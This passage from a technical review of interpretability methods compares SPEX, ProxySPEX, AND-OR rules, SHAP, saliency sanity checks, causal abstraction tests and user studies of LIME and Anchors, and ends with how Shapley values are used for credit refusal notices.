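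| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – |

SPEX beat LIME in every group, which is good evidence that combinations matter for these outputs. On the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 weights, fewer than one for every ten words. Its perfect result on the shortest reviews means much less, because it used an average of 370 weights and a ten-word review has only 1,024 masked versions, fewer than the number of runs in SPEX's plan. The low-order indices were about as good as SPEX wherever they could run, so SPEX's main advantage is that it also works on long inputs.

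SHAP scores very poorly, which Kang and colleagues call "unsurprising" because Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the unmasked input, not to predict the outputs for masked ones. A negative R² is therefore not evidence that the Shapley values are wrong.

The test keeps each word with a probability of ½, so almost every test version of a 1,000-word review has between 450 and 550 words left. LIME's lower score on the longest reviews is probably due to its linear form rather than the extra weight it gives to versions close to the original. Banzhaf values, which come from a linear fit to uniformly random masks like those in the test, also reached only 0.59 on these reviews.

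In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two other interaction methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, its most important three-sentence combination was exactly the three sentences people had marked. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but the model might use different sentences than people would.

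A more direct test uses a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from five people, and the reader can pull a lever to switch its direction. The puzzle ends with a warning that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must answer whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suspect that the model is overfitted to the original puzzle.

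The 3-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, which mentions a risk of strain. This is odd because that risk is a reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, which confirmed that the sentence was lowering accuracy, as the weights suggested. The remaining text was still readable. But the model still got most answers wrong, so the last sentence explains only a small part of the failure.

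### ProxySPEX: the same fit with fewer runs

Many models take too much compute to run tens of thousands of times per explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten, using the observation that important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large weight together, pairs such as "never" and "fails" usually have one too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one feature from an important combination were also important.

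ProxySPEX uses this pattern as follows:

1. Run the model on random masked inputs and record the scores.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these scores. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A tree that first asks about "never" and then about "fails" can learn that the effect of one depends on the other.
3. Calculate the Fourier weights of the trees, which is possible exactly and without any more runs of the model.
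4. Keep only the largest weights. About 200 were enough in the tests on reviews and captions.

The tests covered sentiment, HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images, where the features were image patches and words. For a 300-word review, ProxySPEX was allowed roughly 5,000 to 20,000 runs. Its predictions of masked outputs were about 15% to 25% better than those of a linear model fitted with LASSO. The gap widened with more runs because LASSO stopped improving. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when allowed larger numbers of runs. Butler and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with SHAP because Kang and colleagues had already found SHAP much worse than LASSO by this measure.

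ProxySPEX relies on large feature combinations being accompanied by smaller ones. Its trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-feature combinations and no smaller ones. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees fit the model badly, the combinations they find may not reflect the model's reasoning. A close fit doesn't fully remove this risk, because ProxySPEX explains the trees and not the model itself, and trees that use somewhat different combinations can all fit the model closely.

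Another experiment switched off attention heads instead of masking words. It covered the 96 heads in three layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on history questions was measured with 5,000 random selections of heads, and ProxySPEX was then used to decide which heads to keep. On new questions, the reduced model was more accurate than one whose heads were chosen by LASSO. Although this method masks parts of the network itself, the resulting weights still describe only how the heads affect accuracy, not what each head computes.

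### AND and OR rules on language models

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues applied the AND-OR method to more than a dozen open language models, including BERT-Large, Falcon-7B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They took 20 prompts from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. In each prompt, they selected ten meaningful words as features and left the rest of the text in place. The 50 to 150 rules per prompt mentioned earlier come from these tests.

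In the examples shown, the sum of the rules follows the model's score closely over all 1,024 masked inputs. The rules are extracted from these same scores, so the match mainly shows that the small weights dropped during extraction matter little. SPEX faces a harder test on long texts because it has to predict the scores for masked inputs it has almost certainly never run.

The two approaches still support each other. Kang and colleagues use a different kind of weight, much longer texts and masked inputs chosen independently of the ones they fit, and they also find that a short list of combinations predicts a good part of the output. It is therefore one of the better-supported claims about language models that their behaviour under masking has a compact description. For long texts, though, the description is far from complete, with an R² of 0.71 for the longest reviews and 0.55 for the longest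 DROP paragraphs.

### Rules that two models share

Lou and colleagues also asked whether different language models use the same rules. They gave two models the same prompt and counted a rule as shared if both models had it with the same sign. They report three differences between shared rules and the rest:

- Shared rules are fewer but stronger. There were between 2 and 22 of them on average, compared with 58 to 78 non-shared ones.
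- They are simpler, with fewer words per rule.
- They cancel less. Most shared rules raise the score of the predicted word, while the positive and negative weights of the non-shared rules largely offset each other.

Between the more advanced models, shared rules accounted for 61% to 77% of the score, even when the models came from different companies. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models are converging on a common set of inference patterns.

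The percentage is easy to misread because positive and negative weights cancel before the totals are compared. Suppose the shared rules add up to +4, while the non-shared rules have weights of +10 and −8, which add up to +2. The shared rules then account for 4/6, or 67%, of the score. But the absolute weights of the non-shared rules add up to 18, more than four times those of the shared rules. Two models can therefore score 67% even when their rules are mostly different.

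Shared rules are also doubtful evidence of a shared computation, because models with the same scores have the same AND weights even if they compute those scores differently. Lou and colleagues also chose a word to predict that both models ranked highly, which makes the models' scores more alike from the start.

The differences between shared and non-shared rules could have the same origin. If two models' scores differed only by small random amounts, those differences would, like noise, hardly affect the weights of single words, but their effect would grow with the size of the combination. The models would therefore agree on simple rules and disagree on complex ones. Since random differences are as often positive as negative, the weights they produce would tend to cancel. Strong rules would also be more likely to pass the threshold in both models. All three findings could appear even if the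 models had no inference patterns in common beyond similar outputs. A useful control would be to add random noise to one model's scores, extract the rules again, and count how many remain.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the AND weights of two models before and after distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The comparison uses the strongest tenth of the weights in each model, where chance alone would give an overlap of about 10%. Before distillation, the overlap was 20% to 22% for three students. After distillation with six different methods, it was 21% to 32%, and it fell slightly in only one of the 18 cases.

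Training on a teacher's outputs can therefore increase the number of shared rules, as expected from the arithmetic, but the increase is small and most of the strongest rules still differ. Similar outputs may not fully explain the increase, because distillation may also change the student's internal steps. Still, a study of shared rules should first account for how similar the models' outputs are.

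Lou and colleagues' finding is still interesting as a fact about behaviour. Advanced models from different companies seem to respond to missing words in similar ways, at least for a few strong combinations.

### Inputs the model was never trained on

Almost every test in this section faces a more general objection. People rarely write reviews in which a symbol replaces half of the words, so the model has had little or no training on such texts. Its score may drop because the missing words mattered, or because the model reacted strangely to damaged text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that with the usual replacements, the measured effect of removing a feature reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the feature does.

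A high R² does not resolve this objection, because even an explanation that perfectly predicts the model's scores on damaged texts describes only how the model treats those texts. Applying it to ordinary texts requires assuming that the model treats both in much the same way.

One reply is to retrain the model, as a procedure called ROAR does. It removes an explanation's highest-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on inputs with missing features, unfamiliarity with such inputs can no longer explain a drop.

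But ROAR tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from prior arrests, and neighbourhood carries almost the same information. A model retrained without arrests can use neighbourhood instead and be nearly as accurate. ROAR would then make arrests look unimportant, although the original model relied on them entirely. Retraining measures how much information the other features contain about the answer. This is useful for studying a dataset but can mislead readers about a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common form because it changes the model as well as the input.

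Another reply is to train the model from the start to handle missing words. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. During training, the program masks a random share of the words in a text, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The model therefore learns a meaning for the missing-word symbol, and masked inputs are a normal part of its training data. The model also makes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. On standard benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computation.

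This is the stronger of the two replies, because the tester can mask words without changing the model. It still leaves a problem of interpretation. A model that has learned to restore missing words may guess them from the context. If someone masks "not" in "The film was not bad at all", the words "at all" make "not" a likely guess, and the score may hardly change. The test would show that "not" was easy to infer, not that the model ignores the word when it is there. (The conditional version of SHAP raises a similar difficulty, because it also fills the gap with values that fit the rest of the input.)

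This also doesn't help with models that already exist. Fine-tuning them on masked texts changes their parameters, so the explanation then applies to the new version. For an existing model, the safest tests are probably those that leave an ordinary text behind, such as deleting the last sentence of the trolley problem. These tests can check only a few predictions at a time, but they rule out the possibility that a mask confused the model.

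## Comparing explanations with the model's internal activity

Masking changes a network's input. To study how the network turns an input into an output, researchers can instead keep the input fixed and change the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes the input. In this kind of intervention, a researcher overwrites some activations partway through a run, lets the rest of the network continue as usual, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run.

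An intervention can distinguish the two programs from the first section, which give identical scores. One has a switch that the word "not" turns on, and the other stores phrases and has no switch. If someone gives the review "bad" to the program that has the switch and turns the switch on by hand, the score changes from −2 to +1, although "not" is not in the input.

Most interventions on networks take one of these forms:

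- Ablation replaces an activation with zero or, as in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), with its average over a set of reference inputs.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.
- Steering adds a chosen amount to an activation.

If ablating a unit removes a behaviour, the network probably needs that unit for the behaviour on the tested inputs. If steering the unit produces the behaviour, the unit can cause it in that context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that both methods can push activations outside their normal range, a problem similar to the one with masked texts. Controls help with this. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts an effect as specific only if matched random interventions do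 not produce it. It also calls an activation "sufficient" if raising it improves the model's answers, which is much weaker than the guarantee an abductive explanation gives.

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because networks often keep the same information in several places. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing one internal pattern that responded to a name reduced that name's lead over the other by an average of 0.67, compared with a usual lead of 3.71. Yet removing 15 such patterns at once left 98% of the answers correct. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model with built-in logic units. Ablating a unit that distinguished words like "the" from words with more content made almost no difference. But removing the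 direction in which all such units write this information did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

### Scrambling the weights

The best-known early test of explanations against a network's internals changed the network's parameters, or weights, rather than its activations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which show attributions as a heat map over an image. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and recalculated the map at each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change.

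Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced nearly the same map even for a completely random network. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any trained model. An outline of a bird could easily convince someone that the network recognises birds by shape, even though the outline comes mostly from the picture.

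In the 2018 test, the result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure used. The bird stayed visible after several layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score changed little. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradient is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation close to zero after randomising only the last layer. The 2018 test therefore does not prove that Integrated Gradients maps are independent of the model.

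Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later found problems with the test, which they described in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, since two random maps have nothing in common. They also showed that a correct map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, whatever the weights in the layers above. In a network with connections that skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with blurred patches and measured the change in output.

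The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes to the test: averaging over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise, and measuring how much more complex the map becomes when all the weights are random.

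Even a repaired test can only expose a map that has little to do with the trained network; it can't show that a map describes the network's steps. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Scrambling the weights also scrambles the outputs, so a method that uses only outputs, such as SHAP, can pass easily.

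### SHAP scores for internal patterns

A more direct comparison requires internal units that people can interpret. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns have a recognisable meaning. Researchers also call these patterns features, so they are called "internal features" here.

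Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can tell which internal features affect a language model's output. They used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 internal features, and sentences from film reviews:

1. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the internal features active at its last token. It was right 76% of the time.
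2. They calculated SHAP scores for the probe's predictions and averaged them over 2,000 sentences.
3. They selected the 116 internal features that had a non-zero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. They steered each one and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the scores and these effects, once for their sizes and once with plus and minus signs.

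| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values therefore indicated only weakly how much an internal feature matters, and they did not indicate whether it makes the output more positive or more negative. The probe's own weights, which take no extra calculation, indicated the direction much better.

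The formula explains a good part of this. For a linear probe, the averaged SHAP score of an internal feature is

weight × (average activation in the explained sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is mostly random. Multiplying the weight by this difference destroys the weight's information about direction. The weight alone shows how the probe's score changes when the internal feature becomes more active, and steering also works by making the feature more active.

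Averaging is less of a problem for a single sentence's SHAP scores, because an internal feature that is active in the sentence is usually above its average, which gives its score the same sign as its weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, among the internal features active in a sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of ablation effects, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. The near-zero result in the table is a good reason not to infer a direction from averaged SHAP scores, but it is weaker evidence against SHAP scores for individual predictions.

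The comparison also involves two different models, since SHAP explained the probe but the effects came from GPT-2. A probe learns which information is available in a layer, and GPT-2 may not use that information in the same way, or at all. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know what matters in the language model. But the correlation can be low because the probe and GPT-2 use information differently, even if SHAP describes the probe perfectly.

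They repeated the study with a small neural network as the probe. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none had a reliable correlation with direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about the language model. The positive results are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten random sets of 20 internal features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

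In another experiment, the researchers made known changes to the text, either adding a clause such as "it was awful" to neutral sentences or deleting the only emotional word from a review. After an addition, an internal feature whose activation had changed ranked higher in SHAP than an unaffected one 79% of the time. After a deletion, this happened 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect that deleting a word changes many internal features, each by too little to detect.

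### Rules for layers, units and attention heads

In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for logic rules inside networks by extending the AND-OR method of Zhang's group to intermediate layers. The method needs a single score, but a layer produces thousands of numbers, so they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, ran it on masked images, and extracted AND and OR terms from its scores. In most networks, the early and middle layers gradually acquired the terms found at the output, along with many others that the later layers removed.

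This method describes the computation more closely than terms from the final output do, because two networks with the same outputs can have different terms in their middle layers. But Cheng and colleagues only masked inputs and fitted the terms to the classifiers' scores, without changing any activations. As with the probe in the SHAP study, the added classifier also makes it unclear why a term disappears between two layers. The network may have discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

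*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes VisionLogic, which extracts rules from units in an image classifier's last hidden layer. A unit counts as "on" when its activation passes a threshold. The rule for an image lists the units that are on, and the rule for a class joins the lists from its training images with OR. To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers cover part of the image with random noise and check whether the unit switches off. People then look at many of the regions that switch the unit off when covered and name what they have in common. One unit responds to the beaks of several bird species, and another to foxes' ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

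Geng and colleagues call this causal validation, and it shows that a region of the image affects a unit. It doesn't test whether the unit affects the class as the rule states, because they never edited the units. To assess this, they compared the rules' predictions with the networks' predictions. The exact rules fitted the training images too closely, so the researchers replaced the rules with a score based on how often each unit is on for a class. The score agreed with the four networks they tested on 62% to 72% of images. The networks multiply each unit's activation by a weight and add up the results, with no thresholds. Pushing units just above or below the rules' thresholds would show whether the on-off description is accurate.

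Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from the weights of GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they calculated which earlier words it attends to and whether the information it copies from them raises or lowers the activation of a given internal feature. In a typical rule, an internal feature becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. Other rules depend on a word being absent. For example, one internal feature is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" occurs in the text, because that word draws attention away from the part of the address that would activate the feature. A few rules depend on how often a word occurs.

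About 100 if–then rules predicted fairly well when most internal features would be active, though the predictions got worse in later layers. Friedman and colleagues tested the absence rules by adding copies of the distracting word to the start of a text, without editing activations. The activation fell as they added more copies. Because the rules come from the weights, they can differ between two networks with identical outputs. The rules explain the activity of one internal feature, but they do not show how that activity affects the next word.

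*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) did involve changing a model's internal activity. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The researchers measured how much internal features other than the strongest one contribute at a neuron, and trained crosscoders to keep that contribution small. They then ablated everything except the strongest internal feature at each neuron of one layer in a small language model. With an ordinary crosscoder, this kept 10% of the performance that the full set of internal features had recovered, and with one of the new crosscoders it kept 63%. This is evidence about how information combines inside the model, but the measure is a single number for each pair of internal features, so it doesn't show whether they combine as an AND, an OR or something else.

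### Rules that predict what an ablation will do

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, combined if-then rules with interventions. They gave the language model Qwen2-7B arithmetic problems with numbers below 300, and it solved 72% of them. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activation of one neuron with its average. In this paper, a neuron is one number in the output of a layer's feed-forward part. For 135 neurons, the replacement changed the outcome in a substantial share of problems. For each of these neurons, they looked for a rule, built from conditions such as "the result is between 175 and 200", that predicts which answers will change.

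For 114 of the neurons, the rule scored at least 0.70 on held-back problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 41 reached this level when the rules were scored on all eligible problems, so the larger number may overstate the rules' accuracy. A control search started from deliberately false rules about when the model succeeds. Across all the experiments, it found rules that were accurate on held-back examples for 124 neurons, compared with 399 when the search started from the real rules.

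The interventions mostly confirmed these rules' predictions. But the rules predict when damaging a neuron changes the model's answer, not what the neuron computes. If the model is least certain about large results, almost any damage might affect those first. The rule "the result is large" would then be accurate even if the neuron had nothing to do with the size of numbers.

### What a successful test would need

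The theory of causal abstraction describes a stricter test. The researcher writes a hypothesis about the network's steps as a small program with named intermediate states, then looks for activations that correspond to each state. The researcher makes the same change in the program and the network to see whether their outputs agree. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, in which a network receives the inputs "false" and "true" and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Changing one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". Setting the matching variable in the program to "true" also changes the program's answer to "true".

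The new value usually comes from another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines an interchange intervention as running the model on a base input while setting some of its variables to the values they would have for a different, source input. For example, if the base is "bad" and the source is "not", the program with a switch predicts that the score will change from −2 to +1. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, counts a hypothesis as an abstraction of a language model if every matched pair of interventions gives the same output. This rarely holds for real networks, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports the share of pairs whose outputs agree.

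That share can be misleading. If 90% of the swaps are not supposed to change the answer, a network in which the swap does nothing will match the hypothesis 90% of the time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the intermediate steps of a logical argument inside BERT, therefore concentrated on pairs where the answer should change. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the usual measure considers only the final output and ignores the hypothesis's other variables and how they depend on one another. A thorough test would also check these variables and their dependencies, and would use new inputs, because a search through thousands of activations may find one that fits by luck.

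*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) comes close to a successful test. The task uses three-word sequences of arbitrary words. In the ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first ("lamp river lamp"), and in ABB it repeats the second. Earlier research had proposed that some of a language model's attention heads first represent the words as variables, others then work out the pattern, and others finally retrieve the right word. The proposed intermediate state is the pattern, which should be independent of the words.

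Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B two words with no examples to show which pattern to follow. The model answered with the first word, completing the ABA pattern, 1% of the time, and with the second word, completing the ABB pattern, 8% of the time. Wessel then copied in the activations of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from a run with ten examples. On the same prompts, the model answered with the first word 56% of the time when the activations came from an ABA run, and with the second word 73% of the time when they came from an ABB run. When Wessel copied randomly chosen heads instead, the ABA figure was less than 1%, no higher than without copying.

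Both runs ended with the same two words, so the copied activations might have contained the answer itself rather than the pattern. Copying only the heads that retrieve the word gave just 18% for ABA, which counts against that possibility. In Llama 3.1-8B, Wessel copied only the heads that work out the pattern. This gave 36% when the runs used entirely different words, about the same as the 39% with matching words. Those heads therefore seem to carry the pattern in Llama, though in Gemma part of the effect depended on the words.

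The test is incomplete, because many prompts did not follow the copied pattern and the task is very simple. The rule also came from the task's design and earlier work on these heads. Nobody extracted it with SHAP, Anchors or the AND-OR method.

The same kind of test could be applied to an AND term. If a trained network has the scores of the invented sentiment model and really computes the term "not AND bad: +3", it should contain an activation that is on only when both words are present. Turning this activation off for "not bad" should lower the score from +1 to −2, and turning it on for "bad" should raise the score from −2 to +1. A network with a negation switch would give the same results, so the test also needs the empty review. Turning on the AND term there should give +3, while turning on a negation switch should leave the score at 0, because there is no "bad" to reverse. HarsanyiNet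 has units for AND terms by design, but nobody seems to have published a test like this for the AND and OR terms of an ordinary network.

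## What people and institutions conclude from attributions and rules

Few people who read an explanation can rerun the model or edit its activations. A refused loan applicant, for example, has a short list of reasons and must infer from it what the model would do if the application were different.

Supporters of rules think rules make it easier to tell which inputs an explanation applies to. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that with an if-then rule, "one knows exactly when it applies and when it does not". A LIME coefficient doesn't specify this, so a reader has to guess which other inputs it applies to.

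### Predicting a model after reading its explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the claim when they introduced Anchors. Their 26 participants were students who had taken, or were taking, a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions, then saw one explanation, then a second, and after each step predicted the model's output for ten new people. Students did this for two models, one predicting income and the other re-arrest after prison, and saw LIME explanations for one and anchors for the other. They were told to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

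| Model | Explanations seen | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 29.8 |
| Income | one LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28.5 |
| Income | one anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Income | two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 37.8 |
| Income | two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 10.5 |
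| Re-arrest | none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 35.7 |
| Re-arrest | one LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest | two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 24.4 |
| Re-arrest | two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 19.2 |

(The figures for all questions are the product of the two columns before them.)

Students with anchors were faster in all four comparisons and usually right when they answered. But they answered far fewer questions, and students with LIME got more right overall in every comparison. The samples are also small, with about 13 students per method and model. The 97.8% for one anchor on re-arrest comes from roughly 32 answers.

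Anchors had their clearest success with a model that answers questions about photographs. For two photographs, students with anchors were right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time when they answered, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% for students with LIME. On the first photograph, LIME seems to have made students more confident but not more accurate. It raised the share of questions they answered from 39.8% to 71.5%, while the share of their answers that were right fell slightly, from 61.5% to 57.5%.

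A simulation in the same paper helps explain this. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every new case was right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues then let the simulated user answer only above a confidence cut-off, which they tuned on the test cases until LIME was as precise as anchors. LIME then covered more cases than anchors for five of the nine models. The weights therefore contained about as much usable information as the anchors, but the right cut-off varied between 67% and 91%, and a real reader has no way to know it. This is good evidence for the claim that rules make their limits clear, but not for the broader claim that they teach readers more about the model.

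How "I don't know" answers are counted also affects which method does better. If the students had tossed a coin on those questions instead, anchors would be ahead in two of the four comparisons in the table and LIME in the other two.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict the outputs of two models, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that predicts income. The students had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they had to answer every question. In one test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases, first without explanations and then with them. In the other, they saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the output for an edited version. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by knowing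 the right answer.

| | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Change with LIME, in percentage points | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Change with Anchors, in percentage points | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. LIME on the income data produced a clear gain, the only significant result among ten combinations of method and dataset. That result is fragile, because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests, and some combinations had as few as three participants. The study shows that the advantage of anchors in the 2018 study may not carry over to readers who have to answer every question, but it does not show that LIME is better than Anchors.

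One test item shows why. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. LIME did no better, giving five words tiny weights and leaving nearly all of the score to the constant term. After seeing an explanation, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right.

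On other questions, one attribution method helps more than another. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked crowd workers whether a model's output would rise if a given feature increased. Each group of 20 workers practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more. Workers with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, workers with SHAP 41.4%, and workers with no explanation 48.6%. The researchers also trained a program to answer the same questions from the same information. After training on 1,000 examples, it was right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% with no explanation.

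The program's results suggest that the workers failed for different reasons with SHAP and LIME. SHAP's scores contain little information about this question, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues would suggest. Better training would therefore probably not have helped the workers much. LIME's coefficients contain nearly all the information needed, but many workers did not learn to use it.

The ranking reversed when Chen and colleagues asked a different question. In some datasets, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Workers looked at plots explaining the model's predictions for 1,000 people and judged whether its training data had this fault. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with only the model's predictions. It therefore makes little sense to call an explanation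 method helpful without naming the question it helps with.

Readers' ratings of explanations don't replace such tests. Hase and Bansal had participants rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate answers. In Lee and colleagues' user study of SELOR, the model that predicts through a rule, people agreed with rules as reasons more often than with linear weights. Agreement measures plausibility, and people can agree with a reason that the model never used.

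Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, showed three experts rules and attributions side by side for a model of weather data. All three said they could identify the features behind a prediction, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. They found it hard to see how features interact, and the meteorologist, who had less experience with explanation methods, also struggled to connect the rules with the attributions. The study collected ratings and interviews but didn't test whether the experts could predict the model's output, so it can't show whether seeing both forms helps people do that.

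A person can predict a model's outputs without understanding why it produces them. For example, a reader could predict the scores of the two programs from the first section, one with stored phrases and one with a switch, without knowing which is running. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they treat the ability to predict a model as a sign of this understanding. Prediction studies measure what readers learn about a model's behaviour, but they cannot show that an explanation describes its computation, however accurate the readers become.

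### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine what this requires of an explanation. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how to select the reasons.

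The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that these duties apply fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the law and the official commentary remain in force. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but kept the duty to notify applicants.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce these notices with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

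1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, with the reference profile as the baseline and the log-odds of default as the score.
4. Name the factors with the largest values as the principal reasons.

With a single baseline, a factor the model ignores gets a contribution of zero, which suits a law that allows lenders to cite only factors they actually scored.

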